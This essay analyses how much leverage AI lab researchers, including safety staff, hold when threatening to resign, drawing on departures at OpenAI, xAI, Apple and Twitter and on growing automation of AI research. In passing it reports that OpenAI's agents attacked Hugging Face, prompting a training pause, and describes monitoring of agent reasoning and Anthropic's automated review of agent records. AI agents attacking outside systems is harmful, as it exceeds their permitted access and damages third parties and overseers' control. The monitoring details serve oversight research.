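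High pay doesn't show that a researcher is irreplaceable. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that companies set such pay by asking what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. The premium goes to whoever can do the work that is currently limiting progress, so a researcher can lose it without becoming less able.

The people Meta was bidding for are very scarce. Aaron Sines, a recruiter quoted by 이, estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide can build and release a large general model, far below the talent-pool estimates that Belfield used. These people have learned from failed experiments which data to discard and what to change in the next model, and little of this appears in published papers. Chinese researchers call this knowledge the "recipe". 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* credits ByteDance's progress in video generation largely to Zhou Chang, whom it hired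 from Alibaba in 2024. The same article reports that some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews, so a competitor can benefit even before hiring anyone.

Labs nevertheless cope with a great deal of turnover. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures cited by 宁. At Anthropic, whose research staff grew by about 150%, the median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years. A lab can evidently absorb many newcomers if enough experienced people stay to teach them. Some losses are temporary. Lilian Weng left OpenAI to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines and has reportedly since gone back, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). According to the same article, frequent departures delay projects, unsettle those who remain and force labs to pay repeatedly for the same few people.

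### When the people building the models leave

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020, and roughly a dozen colleagues left with him or soon afterwards to found Anthropic. OpenAI had fewer than 200 employees at the time. Those who left included the first author of the paper on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, and the researchers who led its work on how models improve with more data and computing power.

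OpenAI's products did not visibly suffer after the departures. It released a programming model in 2021, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, though it might have moved faster with the people it lost. It also didn't change its policy, and kept selling access to its models and took more money from Microsoft. But the departures created its strongest competitor, Anthropic, which is now worth more than a trillion dollars. 钟 cites an estimate by the data firm SignalFire that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to move to OpenAI.

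An executive who looked only at the next two years would have thought the departures did the lab little harm. The loss was probably enormous, but it took about five years to become obvious, and a threat to resign gives staff leverage only to the extent that management foresees the loss.

The loss of xAI's founders was more complete. Half had left by February 2026, including Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning, and Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure before moving to OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). By 28 March all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left, and Musk said he was rebuilding the company "from the foundations up" (The Next Web, 2026). But the merger with SpaceX in February, after several founders had left, valued xAI at $250 billion. In September the company, now called SpaceXAI, was still prominent enough that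 its support for Amodei's call for a slowdown made the news.

It is hard to tell how much of xAI's trouble came from the departures. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, reportedly resigned amid tension over demands to improve the company's models, so disappointing models may have caused some of the exits. Musk also implied that he had pushed people out. If he did, he expected xAI to be better off without them.

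Apple may have suffered more from losing fewer people. About a dozen important researchers and engineers left its AI organisation in 2025, when the team building its main models had only 50 to 60 members. After Pang, the team's leader, left, Apple promoted a successor from within the team, divided the team among more managers and, that December, announced a new head of AI. In January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini. Losing Pang and several of his colleagues probably made that agreement more likely. But Apple had been considering outside models before Pang left, and this may have helped drive researchers away.

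### Twitter after the ultimatum

Twitter is the best-known case of a technology company running with a fraction of its staff. Musk bought it in October 2022 and soon dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. On 16 November he emailed the rest, giving them until the next day to commit to an "extremely hardcore" way of working or leave with three months' pay. More than 1,000 reportedly left. The following April, Musk told the BBC that the workforce had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500.

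The site kept running, though many people had expected it to collapse. It had some outages, including one in March 2023 when a faulty change broke links and images, but the company also added features. A lab that lost four-fifths of its staff could probably keep selling its existing models for some time.

Twitter's revenue suffered much more. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That month Meta launched a competitor, Threads, which gained 100 million users in five days. Most of the lost advertising was probably due to Musk's behaviour and advertisers' worries about what would appear beside their adverts, not a shortage of engineers. But he had also cut the teams that dealt with abuse, and Australia's online safety regulator later reported that the company had 80% fewer trust and safety engineers.

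The comparison with Twitter has two large weaknesses. Twitter could survive with an old product, but a lab that stops improving its models may lose its customers within months to a competitor with better ones. Musk also wanted a smaller company, so a threat by his staff to leave would have offered him part of what he wanted.

### Safety staff and the work that depends on them

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. Those who left included the group's two leaders, Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo told Fortune that the people leaving had not coordinated, and that he thought they were "sort of individually giving up" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

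OpenAI's releases continued on schedule. It announced GPT-4o the day before Sutskever said he was leaving, and released its first reasoning model that September. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic. OpenAI created a safety committee in May 2024, appointed Zico Kolter to its board in August, and relaxed its exit agreements after the press exposed them. These changes were useful but required little sacrifice from the company. Goldman also reported that some remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, so OpenAI did not lose all of the research when it disbanded their team.

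Safety staff are a small minority at a lab. Thirty people would have been about 4% of OpenAI's 770 employees in November 2023. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that in February 2026 the company dissolved another safety-related group, a seven-person team responsible for keeping its work true to its mission. Labs do not regularly publish how many safety staff they employ, but Anthropic has disclosed how it divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of what Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. If all its safety staff left, Anthropic could give that computing power to its capabilities staff, which might speed up its next model in the short run.

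The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers shows in more detail what work stops when such people leave. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring AI models by reading the reasoning they write down as they work. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes people who say Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang were central to several projects, including a proposed industry standard for keeping that reasoning readable and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied firing them for raising concerns, but the three said nobody had told them in writing which information they had allegedly mishandled, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

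The company's research leaders say they still support an industry-wide commitment to readable reasoning. Such an agreement relies on personal trust between researchers at different labs, which new recruits cannot quickly replace, so departures could delay it. That would not hold up a model, though, and if readable reasoning gets in the way of a more powerful design, the lab may even find it easier to build that design once the objectors have left.

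Safety staff can also argue that they help a lab recruit and keep other employees. If Anthropic's safety teams resigned in protest, some capabilities staff might follow, and some candidates might not apply. According to Exame, Dario Amodei has worried that new recruits are joining for the pay and not the mission, which suggests he thinks the mission helps keep people. The argument is much weaker at a lab whose recruits did not join for its safety record.

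Some safety work also makes a product fit to sell. Goldman notes that people working on AGI safety developed some of the best methods for stopping chatbots from writing malware or giving instructions for bioweapons. A lab keeps those methods when their inventors leave, so the departures would hurt it only when a new model needed new methods.

Safety staff are hardest to do without when a lab cannot proceed until they finish their work. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it needed people who could show that its controls worked before it resumed. A safety team that resigned during such a pause could prolong it and hurt the lab about as much as losing the people who train its models. But management decides when the controls are good enough, and it might lower its standards under commercial pressure.

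Outside evaluators could weaken this leverage further. Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has run a trial with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. If such organisations can test a model, a lab could release it with fewer safety staff of its own. But the evaluators could also refuse to take over the work of a team that had resigned on principle, which would leave the lab worse off than if it had never worked with them.

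### What automation does to the leverage

Labs are handing more of their research to their own models. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic used, devised by the research group Epoch AI, "leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work without people in any area Anthropic measured.

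Anthropic built its index, which it calls a prototype, from internal documents and Slack messages. It used its own models to rate the work, so the 26% depends partly on Claude's judgement of itself. The company also had reasons to want a high number before selling shares and a low one while the public worried about losing control of AI.

OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. By this it meant a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

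In a more independent assessment in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR, which had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which was mainly assisting human researchers. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

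Scott Alexander infers in Astral Codex Ten that staff are running out of time to use their leverage. Suppose research output follows a formula economists often use, Y = L^0.4 × K^0.6, where Y is output, L is staff and K is computing power, including the AI agents that run on it. If a tenth of the staff resign, output falls by 4.1%. If automation lowers the exponent on staff to 0.1 and raises the other to 0.9, the same resignations reduce output by only 1.0%.

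Research may by then be worth ten times as much, in which case the smaller percentage would amount to about two and a half times the original loss. But a delay to the next model would also cost about ten times as much. To give way, management would then need to be almost four times as sure that the group would leave, so staff can become more valuable and still lose leverage.

Exame reports that some researchers already fear losing bargaining power as AI takes over part of their work, and are hurrying to become financially secure first. That fear makes a threat to resign less believable, because someone who thinks her skills will be worth much less in two years has a strong reason to keep earning now.

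Labs may instead come to depend more on the few people who direct the systems. The formula above assumes that computing power can always at least partly make up for missing staff. If each agent needs a supervisor who understands the project, and nobody else can take over, losing a tenth of the supervisors would idle a tenth of the agents and reduce output by 10%. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, roughly six per Anthropic employee, including those who do no research. A researcher who directs fifty of them might be much harder to spare than one who wrote her own code.

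Staff reported 12-fold gains, but METR estimated only a twofold acceleration. This gap fits the second view. It could mean that something other than routine work, such as human judgement, now limits progress. The limit could also be computing power, or staff may have overestimated their gains. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident in that assessment.

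Automation may also make the supervisors easier to replace. An agent's instructions and results leave a written record, so a successor could learn part of the recipe that only a researcher used to know. A small group of supervisors could organise more easily than a thousand researchers, but a lab could also afford to pay each of them far more to stay.

Most of the people supervising AI agents will probably be capabilities staff, because most of the work is capabilities work. Safety oversight might need very few people, judging by Anthropic's monitoring system. Automated checks flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. A handful of people could handle 50 cases a week, and the company could train others to do it. These reviewers would have real leverage only if Anthropic refused to run its agents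 without them.

### Evidence that could settle the size of the loss

METR has seen some of the most useful evidence on how much departures would hurt a lab. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic gave METR figures on headcount and on which employees were responsible for the company's progress. The joint departure of forty people could delay the next model by months if they accounted for half of that progress, but it would matter much less if the credit was spread across a thousand people. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

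An auditor could also use a lab's records to compare teams that lost a senior researcher with similar teams that did not, measuring how long each took to finish its next project and how long a replacement needed to become useful. The comparison would be most informative where the person left for reasons unrelated to the project, such as illness or a partner's job, because people also leave projects that are already failing. It would not include competitors' gains, which did OpenAI the most harm when Anthropic's founders left.

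In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the effects of automation with measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. A rising capital share would be consistent with staff losing leverage but would not prove it, because a few supervisors could account for little of the spending and still be impossible to replace. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work. If it does, capabilities staff might become easier to replace while safety staff become the bottleneck for releases.

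Almost all current evidence on automated AI research comes from companies' own disclosures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these "patchy, voluntary releases". This gives management an advantage in any dispute. Executives can look up how much the last departures delayed a project, while staff deciding whether to threaten to leave usually know only about their own team.
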